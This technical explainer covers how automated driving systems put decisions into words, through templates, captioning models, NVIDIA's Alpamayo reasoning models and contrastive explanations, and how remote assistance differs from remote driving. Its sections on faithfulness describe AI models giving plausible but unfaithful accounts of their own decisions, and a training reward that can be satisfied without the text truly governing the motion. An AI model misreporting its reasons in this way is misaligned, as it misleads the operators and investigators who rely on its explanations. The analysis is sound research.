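# Natural-Language Explanations of Driving Decisions That Inform People but Do Not Command the Car

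## What counts as an explanation of a driving decision, and who reads it?

A natural-language explanation of a driving decision is a short spoken or written message that gives the reason for an automated vehicle's action, such as braking, waiting or changing lane. It may also describe manoeuvres the vehicle could have made instead. Passengers of driverless taxis, the taxis' remote support staff and the technicians who later inspect the vehicles find different messages useful.

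*Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), broadly defines an explanation as any information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome in a form people can understand, whether text, speech or pictures. A status line such as "braking" does not qualify, because it describes only what the car is doing. Omeiza and colleagues separate the question of what the car is doing from questions about causes: why it did one thing, why it did not do another, and what it would do if circumstances changed.

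The hardware and software that drive such a vehicle form its automated driving system (ADS). The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. While engaged, an ADS can perform the entire driving task: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The driving task does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

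### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger along a street with a single lane in each direction. A delivery van has stopped in the taxi's lane with its hazard lights flashing. To get past, the taxi would have to cross the centre line into the path of oncoming traffic. The taxi stops eight metres behind the van and waits.

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) describes the classical ADS as a chain of separate modules for perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. On this street the chain would run roughly as follows. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw pixels and distance readings. Localisation places the taxi in its lane. Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, including a stationary van eight metres ahead. Prediction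 forecasts each object's movement over the next few seconds, in this case that the van will probably stay put and that an oncoming car will draw level with it in about four seconds.

The planner then compares possible trajectories, each a sequence of positions and times for the vehicle to follow. One keeps the taxi where it is. Another swings left across the centre line, passes the van and returns to the lane. The planner rejects the second trajectory because the van hides most of the oncoming lane, and it selects the first. Finally, the controller turns the selected trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

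Software can produce text at any link of this chain, and the link limits what the text can convey. Text that draws only on perception can report a van in the lane but not why the taxi is waiting, because the ADS has not yet chosen to wait. Text that draws on the planner's comparison can give the reason, which is the poor view of the oncoming lane. Text that draws only on the controller's output can report only that the brakes are on. Published research has focused mostly on perception. Of 20 works that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated as a representative subset, 17 concerned perception and three concerned planning.

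In some newer systems, one neural network may turn sensor readings directly into a trajectory. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and text, produces text as well as a trajectory. An engineer may then have no separate planner output to read the reason from.

### Three readers and three messages

What a reader can do with an explanation depends on who is driving. SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2 a human drives, even when the car steers and brakes for long stretches. At Level 3 the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the ADS drives within limits such as one city district or fair weather, and it brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself when it cannot go on. Level 5 removes those limits. The levels describe technical roles and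 do not assign legal responsibility. They reflect what the manufacturer designed the system to do, which tests cannot fully confirm.

The taxi behind the van is a Level 4 vehicle. Its occupant is a passenger, which in J3016 means a user with no role in operating the vehicle. One sentence is enough for this reader:

> The taxi has stopped because a delivery van is blocking the lane.

A remote operator, who looks at the scene through the taxi's cameras from an office, has to judge what could happen next. The useful message for that job describes the situation and the alternative options, meaning the manoeuvres that the ADS considered or could offer, each with its conditions and consequences:

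- Situation: delivery van stationary in lane, hazard lights on, no driver in view. Taxi stopped for 40 seconds, one passenger aboard.
- Keep waiting: no exposure to oncoming traffic; vehicles are queuing behind.
- Pass on the left: needs 115 metres of clear oncoming lane, of which 60 are visible now; about six seconds across the centre line.
- Turn round and take another street: adds about four minutes; needs a gap in both directions.

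The figure of 115 metres is based on the time it takes to pass the van. The car has to cover about 30 metres at five metres per second, which takes six seconds, and an oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 83 metres in that time. Together they cover 113 metres, so 115 leaves almost no margin. An operator who sees this condition, rather than just a suggestion to pass, can check it against the camera picture and may well decide that it is too tight.

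The maintenance technician reads later, perhaps after a complaint that the taxi blocked the street. This reader needs a decision record, the time-stamped log entry for one decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and software | 14:32:07.4; planner version 8.3 |
| Inputs | Van, stationary, 8.2 m ahead, confidence 0.97; front sensors working |
| Options | Wait; pass left (clear view 60 m, requirement 115 m) |
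| Chosen trajectory | Standstill for the next 5 s |
| Controller | Brake hold requested; brake hold measured |
| Explanation on passenger screen | "The taxi has stopped because a delivery van is blocking the lane." |

The controller line would bore a passenger, but a technician can use it to tell whether the taxi stood still because of a driving decision or a sticking brake.

The literature supports splitting the messages this way, at least in outline. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a general overview, contrasts a user with little technical knowledge, whom a simple explanation may satisfy, with an engineer who needs enough detail to debug the system. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) expects vehicle operators, developers and incident investigators to want very specific explanations, and tests in a simulator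 whether passengers also benefit from them.

Remote operators were added to these lists late. Omeiza and colleagues put passengers among the end-users and the technicians who repair and maintain vehicles in a technical group, but did not list remote operators separately. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) includes them as people outside the vehicle who can assist or drive it. Leaving them out was a gap because the remote operator is the reader best placed to get the taxi past the van, so during the trip a misleading message matters most when the operator is the one reading it.

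### When words become a command

Whether a message is a command depends on what the receiving software does with it, not on its wording. If the words "pass the van" appear on the operator's screen as the name of an option, they are harmless because only a person reads them. If someone sends the same words to an interface through which the planner takes instructions, the taxi may pull out into the oncoming lane.

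An advisory output gives information to a person, and no control software accepts it as an instruction. An executable command is a message that control software accepts and that can change the vehicle's motion or route. A structured request comes from a fixed list and has defined fields, and the ADS may check it before accepting or refusing it. In the van case, the operator might press a button that sends a request to pass an obstacle, with fields for the object, the side and the time the request expires. The ADS would confirm that the van is still there, look for 115 metres of clear lane, and refuse if it found only 60. An ADS that accepted all requests without checking them would be treating them as commands, even if they had defined fields.

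SAE International does not use these three terms, but J3016 makes similar distinctions. It sets apart features that provide status information or warn of hazards because they do not directly affect control of the vehicle's motion. It also describes two cases in which a person makes a request and the ADS decides how or when to carry it out. When a passenger pulls an emergency stop lever in a vehicle without driver controls, the ADS either brings the vehicle to a safe stop, on an adjacent shoulder if there is one, or halts in its path. In a Level 4 car with a steering wheel, the ADS may delay a user's request to take over, for example until the car is through a tight curve.

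A statement of fact can also work as a command. If the planner treats "The oncoming lane is clear" as the last condition it needs for passing, the statement sets the taxi moving as surely as an order would. For example, in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a car drove on past a stopped school bus after a remote agent answered "No" to its question about the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

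An advisory output can still affect how the car drives. The operator reads the options, forms a view and sends a request, so a mistake in the explanation can reach the planner through the operator. The advisory design only prevents the text from controlling the car directly.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

People can help a stranded car remotely in two ways. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote human gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue a trip when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still performs the whole driving task. In remote driving, a remote human performs part or all of that task in real time, including braking, steering and acceleration, and has authority to overrule the ADS.

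Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, illustrated the difference with a case much like the delivery van in an SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A vehicle must cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked one, and it signals a person in the operations centre. If that person steers it past with a joystick, this is remote driving, and she classed the vehicle as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre on its own, this is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4. However, the lower level comes from a design that relies on a human to take over, not from the joystick itself. J3016 includes, for example, a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and then returns to its yard under a remote driver.

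Other bodies define remote assistance in much the same way. AVSC (2023), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, describes it as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. It includes the vehicle's occupants and other road users among the recipients, so an operator who reassures the taxi's passenger is giving remote assistance too. International regulation is less settled. A proposal listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would give "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" the same meaning, support for manoeuvre-level decisions while the ADS keeps the entire driving task. It would replace a passage stating that the working group had failed to agree on definitions.

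The word "advice" in J3016's definition of remote assistance can mislead, because it covers commands that the car executes. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. This is remote assistance because the ADS still does the driving, but the software accepts the instruction and sets the car in motion.

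### Faithful and plausible explanations

The explanation given to the passenger may be wrong even though the van is there. Suppose the perception system had detected, with low confidence, a person stepping out from behind the van, and the planner had stopped for that person. "The taxi has stopped because a delivery van is blocking the lane" would match everything the passenger could see but give the wrong reason. This would matter little to the passenger. A remote operator who read the same explanation, however, would conclude that the taxi was only waiting for a clear oncoming lane and might send a request to pass. A technician would look for a fault in the wrong place.

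In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the system reached its result. It can be either without being the other. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then comments on another model's decisions. Its training rewards it for sounding like a person giving reasons, but doesn't guarantee that those reasons match how the other model reached its decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on faithfulness.

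Faithfulness is also harder to measure than plausibility. Readers can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but nobody can directly observe how a large neural network arrives at its output. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem because these tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

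## How does a driving system put its decision into words?

Engineers can put a driving decision into words in four main ways. They can fill in a sentence template from the planner's variables, have a second model caption the drive, train one network to write out its reasoning before it plans a trajectory, or give one network separate outputs for text and motion. The designs differ in what input the text generator receives and in whether it produces the text before or after the decision, and these differences largely determine which mistakes to expect.

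### Templates filled from planner variables

The planner's variables already hold the information an explanation needs: the chosen action, the rejected option and the condition that option failed. The same entries go into the decision record. After the planner decides, a small program looks up the sentence for this combination in a table and fills in the gaps to produce, for example, "Waiting behind a delivery van. Passing needs 115 metres of clear oncoming lane and 60 are visible." At a pedestrian crossing, the same table gives "Yielding to pedestrian". The program needs almost no computing power.

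A template can be faithful because its sentence comes from the numbers that the planner compared, and an engineer can check this line by line. But if the display software takes the nearest object from the perception list instead of the planner's unmet condition, it will give the van as the reason even when the planner stopped for a half-seen person behind it. Several conditions can also fail at once. If the view is too short and there may be a person in the road, a template with room for one cause prints whichever the programmer ranked first.

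A template also cannot mention anything that is not stored in a variable. If the perception system outputs only the class "vehicle", the operator reads "vehicle" and learns nothing about the hazard lights. The problem is worse when a single network handles the whole driving task and exposes no failed condition, because a template could then describe the planned motion but not give the reason for it.

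### A second model that captions the drive

Kim and colleagues addressed that problem in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). Their driving network turned camera images into two control signals, acceleration and change of course. It also produced an attention map, which marks the parts of the image that the network weighted most heavily. A second network took the video and the control signals as input and generated sentences describing what the car was doing and why. They trained this network to attend to the same regions as the first, so that its sentences would refer to things that could have influenced the driving. For comparison, they also trained a version without that link and called its sentences rationalisations.

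To train the text network, the researchers collected human explanations in a dataset called BDD-X. Annotators watched recorded drives and wrote down each action with a reason for it. Because they were not the drivers, they wrote what a sensible observer would take the reason to be, and a network trained on their sentences learns to do the same.

The attention link only partly makes up for this, because attention on the van looks much the same whether the car is waiting for the van or for somebody beside it. Saliency maps, a related tool that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network, have a worse problem. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) recounts tests in which many of these maps stayed the same after researchers had randomised the network's weights, so they can't have shown much about what the network had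 learned.

The control signals at a single moment add little information about why the car stopped. Behind the van, they show zero speed and an applied brake, as they would at a red light or at the kerb while a passenger gets out. The captioning model therefore has to find the reason in the picture. It would probably write "The car is stopped because there is a van in front of it". That is a good guess, but the model would write the same sentence if the car had actually stopped for the person behind the van.

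A captioning model can describe the decision better when it is given the planned trajectory. A car that plans to stand still for five seconds and one that plans to swing left in two seconds are both stationary at first, so a model given only the brake reading cannot distinguish them. With the trajectory, it can write "waiting" in the first case and "about to pass" in the second. But it still has no access to the 60 and 115 metres, and the trajectory does not show why the car is standing still.

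The chip maker NVIDIA uses a captioning model of this kind to produce training data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes giving a general vision-language model such as GPT-5 a recorded clip at two frames per second, together with the vehicle's trajectory, its speed and a list of elementary motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The model must look for causes only in the first two seconds and use the next six to establish what the vehicle then did. Otherwise it might explain braking by an event that happened after the driver braked. This trajectory is recorded, whereas a captioning model aboard a taxi would read the planned one.

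In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4V, an older general model, without giving it a trajectory. They showed it a single image of a scene much like the taxi's, with a FedEx truck blocking part of the road, and asked for the most suitable action. It recommended turning right because, it wrongly said, the car was in the rightmost lane. When they offered it four actions and asked which were possible, it gave reasons for all four. They chose this one failure case as an illustration, so it gives no error rate, but it does show how easily a model that has not seen the plan can write a fluent reason for any manoeuvre.

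### Reasoning first, trajectory second

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can reverse the order and write its text before it plans. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is a well-documented example. NVIDIA renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in March, according to the project page NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*. For each decision the model goes through three steps:

1. It takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a route instruction. The experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* used two front cameras and two seconds of history.
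2. Its language part writes a short text, the "chain of causation", which names a driving decision and the factors behind it.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in a few passes into a series of accelerations and curvatures. From these, software computes 64 positions at ten per second, a trajectory of 6.4 seconds.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the released model's prompt specifies this order. In the van case, the text might read "Stop and wait behind the delivery van because it hides the oncoming lane". The model writes this before any trajectory exists, so the sentence is a forecast of what the action expert will do. It also leaves out whatever the cameras miss, so with two front cameras the model cannot mention the cars queuing behind the taxi.

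The trajectory may or may not depend on the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert reads the stored internal state of the whole language part, which covers the images, the motion history and the prompt as well as the written reasoning. The expert could therefore respond directly to the image of the van and give the sentence about it little weight. Separate tests are needed to find out which happened in a given case, because the architecture doesn't show it.

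### How NVIDIA trained the chain of causation

In older collections of driving explanations, some sentences urged caution without naming a decision, and others cited sunny weather or a wide road, which had no bearing on what the car did. To avoid these faults, NVIDIA drew up a closed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about lateral movement. Each label names at most one decision of each kind and may cite only factors that were visible beforehand and directly influenced the decision. The list suits the van fairly well because it includes yielding to other traffic and the "out-of-lane nudge", a brief crossing of the lane line to get round a blockage.

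The dataset holds 700,000 video segments. Human annotators were to label about a tenth of the data, and the captioning procedure described above supplied the rest. A second annotator checked each human label, and auditors re-examined 10 to 20 percent of them. NVIDIA graded the automatic labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, its causes and the link between them. GPT-5 agreed with human graders 92 percent of the time. On this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8 percent higher for causal links than free-form text. However, NVIDIA also named GPT-5 as an example of the kind of model that wrote the labels. Both the humans and the models were inferring a driver's reasons from outside, as the BDD-X annotators had.

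Training the model to imitate these labels did not ensure that its trajectory matched its text. *Alpamayo-R1* shows a case in which the text correctly described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed. In another, the text described the car keeping its lane, but the trajectory left it. NVIDIA then added reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The model produced a group of answers for each scene. Each answer's advantage is *r* − *r̄*, where *r* is its reward and *r̄* is the group's average reward, so training favours answers with above-average rewards.

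The reward had three parts. For the first, a large reasoning model compared the generated text with the reference label and graded it from 0 to 5. The second was a rule-based check that the text agreed with the action. It translated the trajectory into elementary motions, extracted the intended behaviour from the text, and gave 1 if the two matched in both speed and steering. It gave 0 if they didn't match or the text couldn't be parsed. The third part rewarded trajectories close to the human driver's path and penalised collisions and jerky motion.

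NVIDIA tried the parts in combination on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network):

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Text–action agreement (0–1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
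| + reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The most instructive result is in the second row, where NVIDIA rewarded only good reasoning. The text improved by almost half on the grader's scale but matched the car's motion less often. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations implies that plausibility can improve while faithfulness declines, as happened here within a single training run.

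The agreement reward more than repaired the damage, but at a score of 0.83, about one answer in six still fails the check. The check compares behaviour and ignores causes, so "stop for the delivery van" and "stop for the person behind the van" both earn 1 if the trajectory stops. The model can also earn the reward either by making the trajectory follow the text or by getting better at predicting in words what the trajectory will be anyway. NVIDIA wants the first, but the reward does not distinguish between them. The reasoning grades are also weaker evidence because the same critic supplied the training reward and graded the results.

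### What NVIDIA reports, and what the text costs

Training on the chain of causation also seems to have improved the driving, by NVIDIA's own measurements. One test compares six predicted trajectories with the path a human driver took, and counts only the closest. On difficult scenes, the average error over six seconds fell from 0.994 metres for a model that produced only trajectories to 0.868 metres for one that reasoned first. On ordinary scenes, the error fell less, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres.

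NVIDIA also ran the model in AlpaSim, a simulator in which the model's own steering changes what it sees next. In 75 difficult scenarios, the car left the drivable area in 11 percent of cases with reasoning and 17 percent without it. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent. *Alpamayo-R1* presents this as a 25 percent reduction, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The distance driven between events in which the car was at fault hardly changed. The other road users replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car.

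Later figures come from other test sets and aren't directly comparable with these. For the released 10-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* gives an error of 1.22 metres over 6.4 seconds on 937 difficult samples. For Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter successor that accepts up to seven cameras, NVIDIA reports 0.911 metres on 1,434 samples, and 0.433 on its own benchmark of driving reasoning. Version 1.5 kept the 6.4-second trajectory and can answer questions as well as write reasoning, according to NVIDIA's model card, *alpamayo 1 5 10b*. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* describes tools published alongside version 1.5 that let developers set their own rewards for agreement between text and trajectory.

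Outsiders can't fully reproduce Alpamayo 1's training. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the model's weights but not its 80,000 hours of driving data or its training recipe. It also claims that a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, a small fraction of Alpamayo's size, beats Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. If that holds up, a good AlpaSim score does not require a large reasoning model.

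Writing the explanation first delays the car's decision. On a powerful graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds per decision, just under the 100 that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit. Generating 40 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) took 70 of those milliseconds, and the version without reasoning took 29 in total. The limit therefore leaves time for a sentence or two, and also listing the remaining options would require a faster model or a slower decision. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests using reasoning only in ambiguous or safety-critical scenes, which would leave routine decisions without any such text.

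NVIDIA drove a test vehicle with Alpamayo-R1 on city streets and reports that no human intervened, but it does not give the distance. In its January 2026 announcement, however, NVIDIA (2026) describes the models as large "teacher" models from which developers derive smaller ones for the vehicle. It later addressed the car's own computer with the smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge and a guide, *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo 2 Edge to humanoid and other robots in a version with 2 billion parameters.

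When a large model acts as a teacher, its explanations may describe decisions that another model made. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* proposes using Alpamayo 2 Super's trajectories and reasoning to evaluate the output of smaller models in vehicles. That may be a useful check, but if a small model stopped the taxi and the large one then writes "stopped for the delivery van", the large model is describing another model's decision, as a captioning model does.

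On its *LLM Info* page, NVIDIA presents the chain of causation as the reason the model chose a manoeuvre and as a way to make decisions auditable for safety validation. A reviewer can compare the text with the motion, but the published agreement scores support the narrower claim that the text usually names the right manoeuvre.

### Separate branches for text and motion

One network can also produce text and motion side by side. XYZ-Drive, built by Patapati and colleagues, takes a front-camera image, an overhead map about 25 metres square and the next point on the route, and combines them into a shared internal state. From that state, an "act" token yields steering and speed, and a "reason" token starts a short text. The same split would work for a system that outputs a full trajectory instead of these two control values.

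Separating the branches saves time because the act branch can steer without waiting for the explanation. If it never reads the generated text, a wrong word cannot affect the steering. But the branches can also contradict each other, because neither receives the other's output to compare with its own. The reason branch might output "Waiting because a delivery van blocks the lane" while the act branch lets the car creep forward at walking pace.

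Patapati and colleagues argue that producing the action and the reason in the same pass eliminates such mismatches. Their published training objective offers little support for this. It penalises deviations from an expert's steering and speed, abrupt changes and collisions, but has no term for the text or for its agreement with the action. They also tested on clips that lack the human explanations of BDD-X, and they report no measure of text quality. The driving gains are also unclear, because the results list a success rate of 95 percent against 80 for the best earlier system, while the conclusion reports a gain of 4 points.

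In XYZ-Drive, a separate collision predictor can override the network's command when contact seems imminent. If it brakes because a cyclist appears from behind the van, the reason branch has already written its text for a different action. Any design that generates its text before a safety override runs has this problem. Having the override write its own message fixes this, and a template is enough for that.

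The table sets the four designs side by side.

| Design | When it writes | Access to planner state | Computing cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | After the decision | Direct, for the variables that engineers expose | Almost none | Names one cause of several, or reads the wrong variable |
| Captioning model | After the decision | None, or only control signals or the trajectory | A second model, which can run later or outside the car | Gives the usual reason for such a scene |
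| Reasoning, then trajectory | Before the trajectory | Shared internal state, but no finished plan yet | High, and the car waits for the text | Motion departs from the text, or the cause is wrong |
| Separate branches | Alongside the motion output | Shared internal state, but not the other branch's output | Extra text generation, which need not delay the car | Text and motion disagree and nothing notices |

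### Why text-similarity scores cannot show faithfulness

Researchers have often graded generated explanations by how closely they resemble sentences people wrote. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many generated words and short word sequences also occur in the human-written sentence. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases.

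Take the case in which the planner stopped for a possible person behind the van. An annotator who watched the video, and saw only the van, has written the reference: "The taxi has stopped because a delivery van is blocking the lane." Three systems produce three sentences:

| Generated sentence | Words that match | Word pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| "The taxi has stopped because a delivery van is blocking the lane." | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
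| "The taxi has stopped because a delivery van is leaving the lane." | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 |
| "The taxi has stopped because a person may be behind the van." | 8 of 12 | 5 of 11 |

The only faithful explanation comes last, behind one that gets the scene backwards.

A better measure of similarity would catch the second sentence, but it would still score the first above the third. The score depends only on the generated text and the reference, while faithfulness also depends on the computation that produced the decision. If two taxis displayed the same sentence about the van, but one had stopped for the van and the other for the person, any such measure would give both the same score. So would a language model that grades the text against a reference answer, however accurately it compares their meanings. This is why the reasoning grade in NVIDIA's experiment could rise while agreement with the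 car's motion fell.

The references can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues found vague entries, such as "follow traffic", and errors in BDD-OIA, a dataset with 21 kinds of human-labelled reasons for driving decisions. One label gives a green traffic light as a reason in a scene where no traffic light is visible. A system that reproduced this label would get full marks even though its cameras could not have detected the light.

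## How does it describe the options it did not take?

A driving system can truthfully describe an option it did not take if its planner considered that option and the software saved the result. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories several times a second, remove those that break a hard limit, and rank the rest by score. The software can save each rejected candidate with the check it failed or the score it received, and a message can then report it. If the software saved nothing, it has to reconstruct the alternative afterwards or make one up.

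### Candidates, limits and costs

*Waypoints Matter* (2026), a study of how best to generate candidates, allowed up to 4,000 of them. Most candidates in such a set differ only slightly from others in speed or path, so a message for a person has to group them into a few manoeuvres, such as waiting or passing on the left.

*Detailed architectural interface* describes this arrangement in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Each candidate trajectory has an identifier for the module that generated it. A safety gate removes candidates that exceed the vehicle's physical limits, cross a forbidden map boundary, or fail the traffic-light or crosswalk checks. A ranker then scores the rest. However, version 2.0.0 does not yet launch the gate and ranker, and its learned planner produces only one candidate by default, which leaves no rejected trajectory to describe.

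The ranking usually rests on a weighted sum:

*J*(τ) = *w*₁*c*₁(τ) + *w*₂*c*₂(τ) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(τ)

Here τ is one candidate trajectory, each *c* measures one undesirable property of it, and each weight *w* sets how much that property counts. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total *J* among those that passed the limits. *Sampling for Model Predictive Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving using Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses five such terms. Typical terms in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022) penalise low average speed, distance from the lane centre, strong acceleration, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and closeness to obstacles.

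Some planners learn their costs, which makes the ranking harder to put into words. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, trains its ranking mainly on expert human driving. If a learned cost is a single number, a message can report that waiting scored better than passing, but not why. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) avoids part of this problem by predicting separate scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. Bagnell also notes that proposing a trajectory the truck cannot physically drive is pointless. An option may therefore be missing from the record because the planner never generated it, which is different from having rejected it.

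### Passing the van: a worked example

In a slight variation on the earlier van case, with illustrative figures, the taxi has a clear view of the oncoming lane and needs five seconds to pass. An oncoming car is 60 metres beyond the point where the taxi would return to its own lane, travelling at 12 metres per second.

The oncoming car will reach that point in 60 ÷ 12 = 5 seconds, at the same time as the taxi, leaving a margin of 0 seconds. The planner requires two seconds, so it rules out passing. Passing would be available only if the oncoming car were at least (5 + 2) × 12 = 84 metres away.

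This car comes 12 metres closer every second, so waiting won't create that gap in front of it. The taxi has to let it go by and then check the next one. If the next car is 120 metres away and approaching at the same speed, the taxi has (120 − 84) ÷ 12 = 3 seconds to start passing.

A simple cost function for comparing the options is *J* = *D* + 4*E*, where *D* is the expected delay and *E* is the time spent in the oncoming lane, both in seconds. The weight of 4 means that the designers would accept four seconds of delay to avoid one second in that lane.

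| Option | Delay *D* | Exposure *E* | Cost *J* | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 0 s | 5 s | 20 | Fails: margin 0 s, 2 s required |
| Wait, then pass | 20 s | 5 s | 40 | Standing still passes; the later pass needs a new check |
| Turn round and take another street | 240 s | 8 s | 272 | Needs a gap in both directions |

Passing now has the lowest cost, and only the hard limit rules it out. If the margin were just another term in the sum, a large enough time saving could outweigh a likely collision. Of the remaining options, waiting is much cheaper than rerouting and stays cheaper until the expected wait exceeds 252 seconds. The operator's screen could then show:

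> The car is waiting behind a delivery van. It decided not to pass because the oncoming car is 60 metres from the end of the manoeuvre and 84 metres are needed. The expected wait is about 20 seconds. Taking another street would add about four minutes.

Some planners rank candidates before checking them. *SGTP* (2026), a planner for racing cars, sorts its candidate trajectories by cost and then picks the lowest-cost one that clears the track boundary and the other cars. Filtering first would give the same winner with the same limits and costs, but it can leave a different record, because the planner may never calculate the cost of the rejected pass. If every candidate violates a limit, SGTP picks the one with the smallest violation. An explanation of that choice would have to mention that the chosen trajectory also broke a limit.

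The reason for an alternative may also be something other than the geometry of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. A vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

### Why wait rather than pass?

People who ask why the taxi is waiting usually have another action in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that every why-question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". A contrastive explanation answers by comparing what happened (the fact) with a particular alternative (the foil). The right answer depends on the foil. The taxi is waiting rather than passing because of the oncoming car, and it is waiting rather than taking another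 street because the detour would add four minutes.

One way to explain why the car rejected an option is to make the planner plan for it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes turning a user's suggestion into a constraint, so that the planner must produce a hypothetical plan that follows it. If the taxi's planner were required to pass, it would return a trajectory with a margin of zero, and the software would compare this with the original plan. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of work on robots, adds that the alternatives in such explanations should be feasible. For example, it would be accurate but not very useful to tell an operator that the taxi could have passed on a wider road.

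Another way is to re-run the scene with one cause changed. If engineers remove only the oncoming car, passing meets the limit and scores better than waiting, so the planner chooses it. If they switch off only the van's hazard lights, the taxi still waits. These results show that the taxi waited because of the oncoming car, not the hazard lights.

This test can fail when two causes are each sufficient on their own. Suppose the perception system has also detected a possible person behind the van. If the software deletes only the person or only the oncoming car, the other still makes the taxi wait, so neither appears to matter. The software would have to delete both together to detect their effect. A scene with ten objects needs ten runs to test single deletions and another 45 to test pairs.

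Another method takes less computation because it compares costs that the planner has already calculated. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) did this for a ship's collision-avoidance system in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*. They filtered the system's candidates for one kind of manoeuvre, such as a turn to port, and used the lowest-cost one as the foil. Their software then found the cost term on which the chosen manoeuvre had the largest advantage over the foil, and filled in a sentence template with a matching measure, such as the closest distance to another vessel.

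For the taxi, this method would explain why waiting is better than rerouting, since the delay is 220 seconds shorter. But it could not explain why the taxi waits rather than passes, because a hard limit rules out passing and waiting has no advantage on either cost term in the table. A usable explanation program therefore has to look up failed checks before it compares costs.

### CEMA: simulating what else could have happened

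Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method called CEMA that runs many variations of a scene. It has three steps:

1. It rolls the recorded scene back to a moment before the action in question.
2. From there it simulates 100 possible continuations, drawing the other vehicles' behaviour from a prediction model. The car performs the action in some runs and not in others.
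3. It looks for what goes with the action across the runs.

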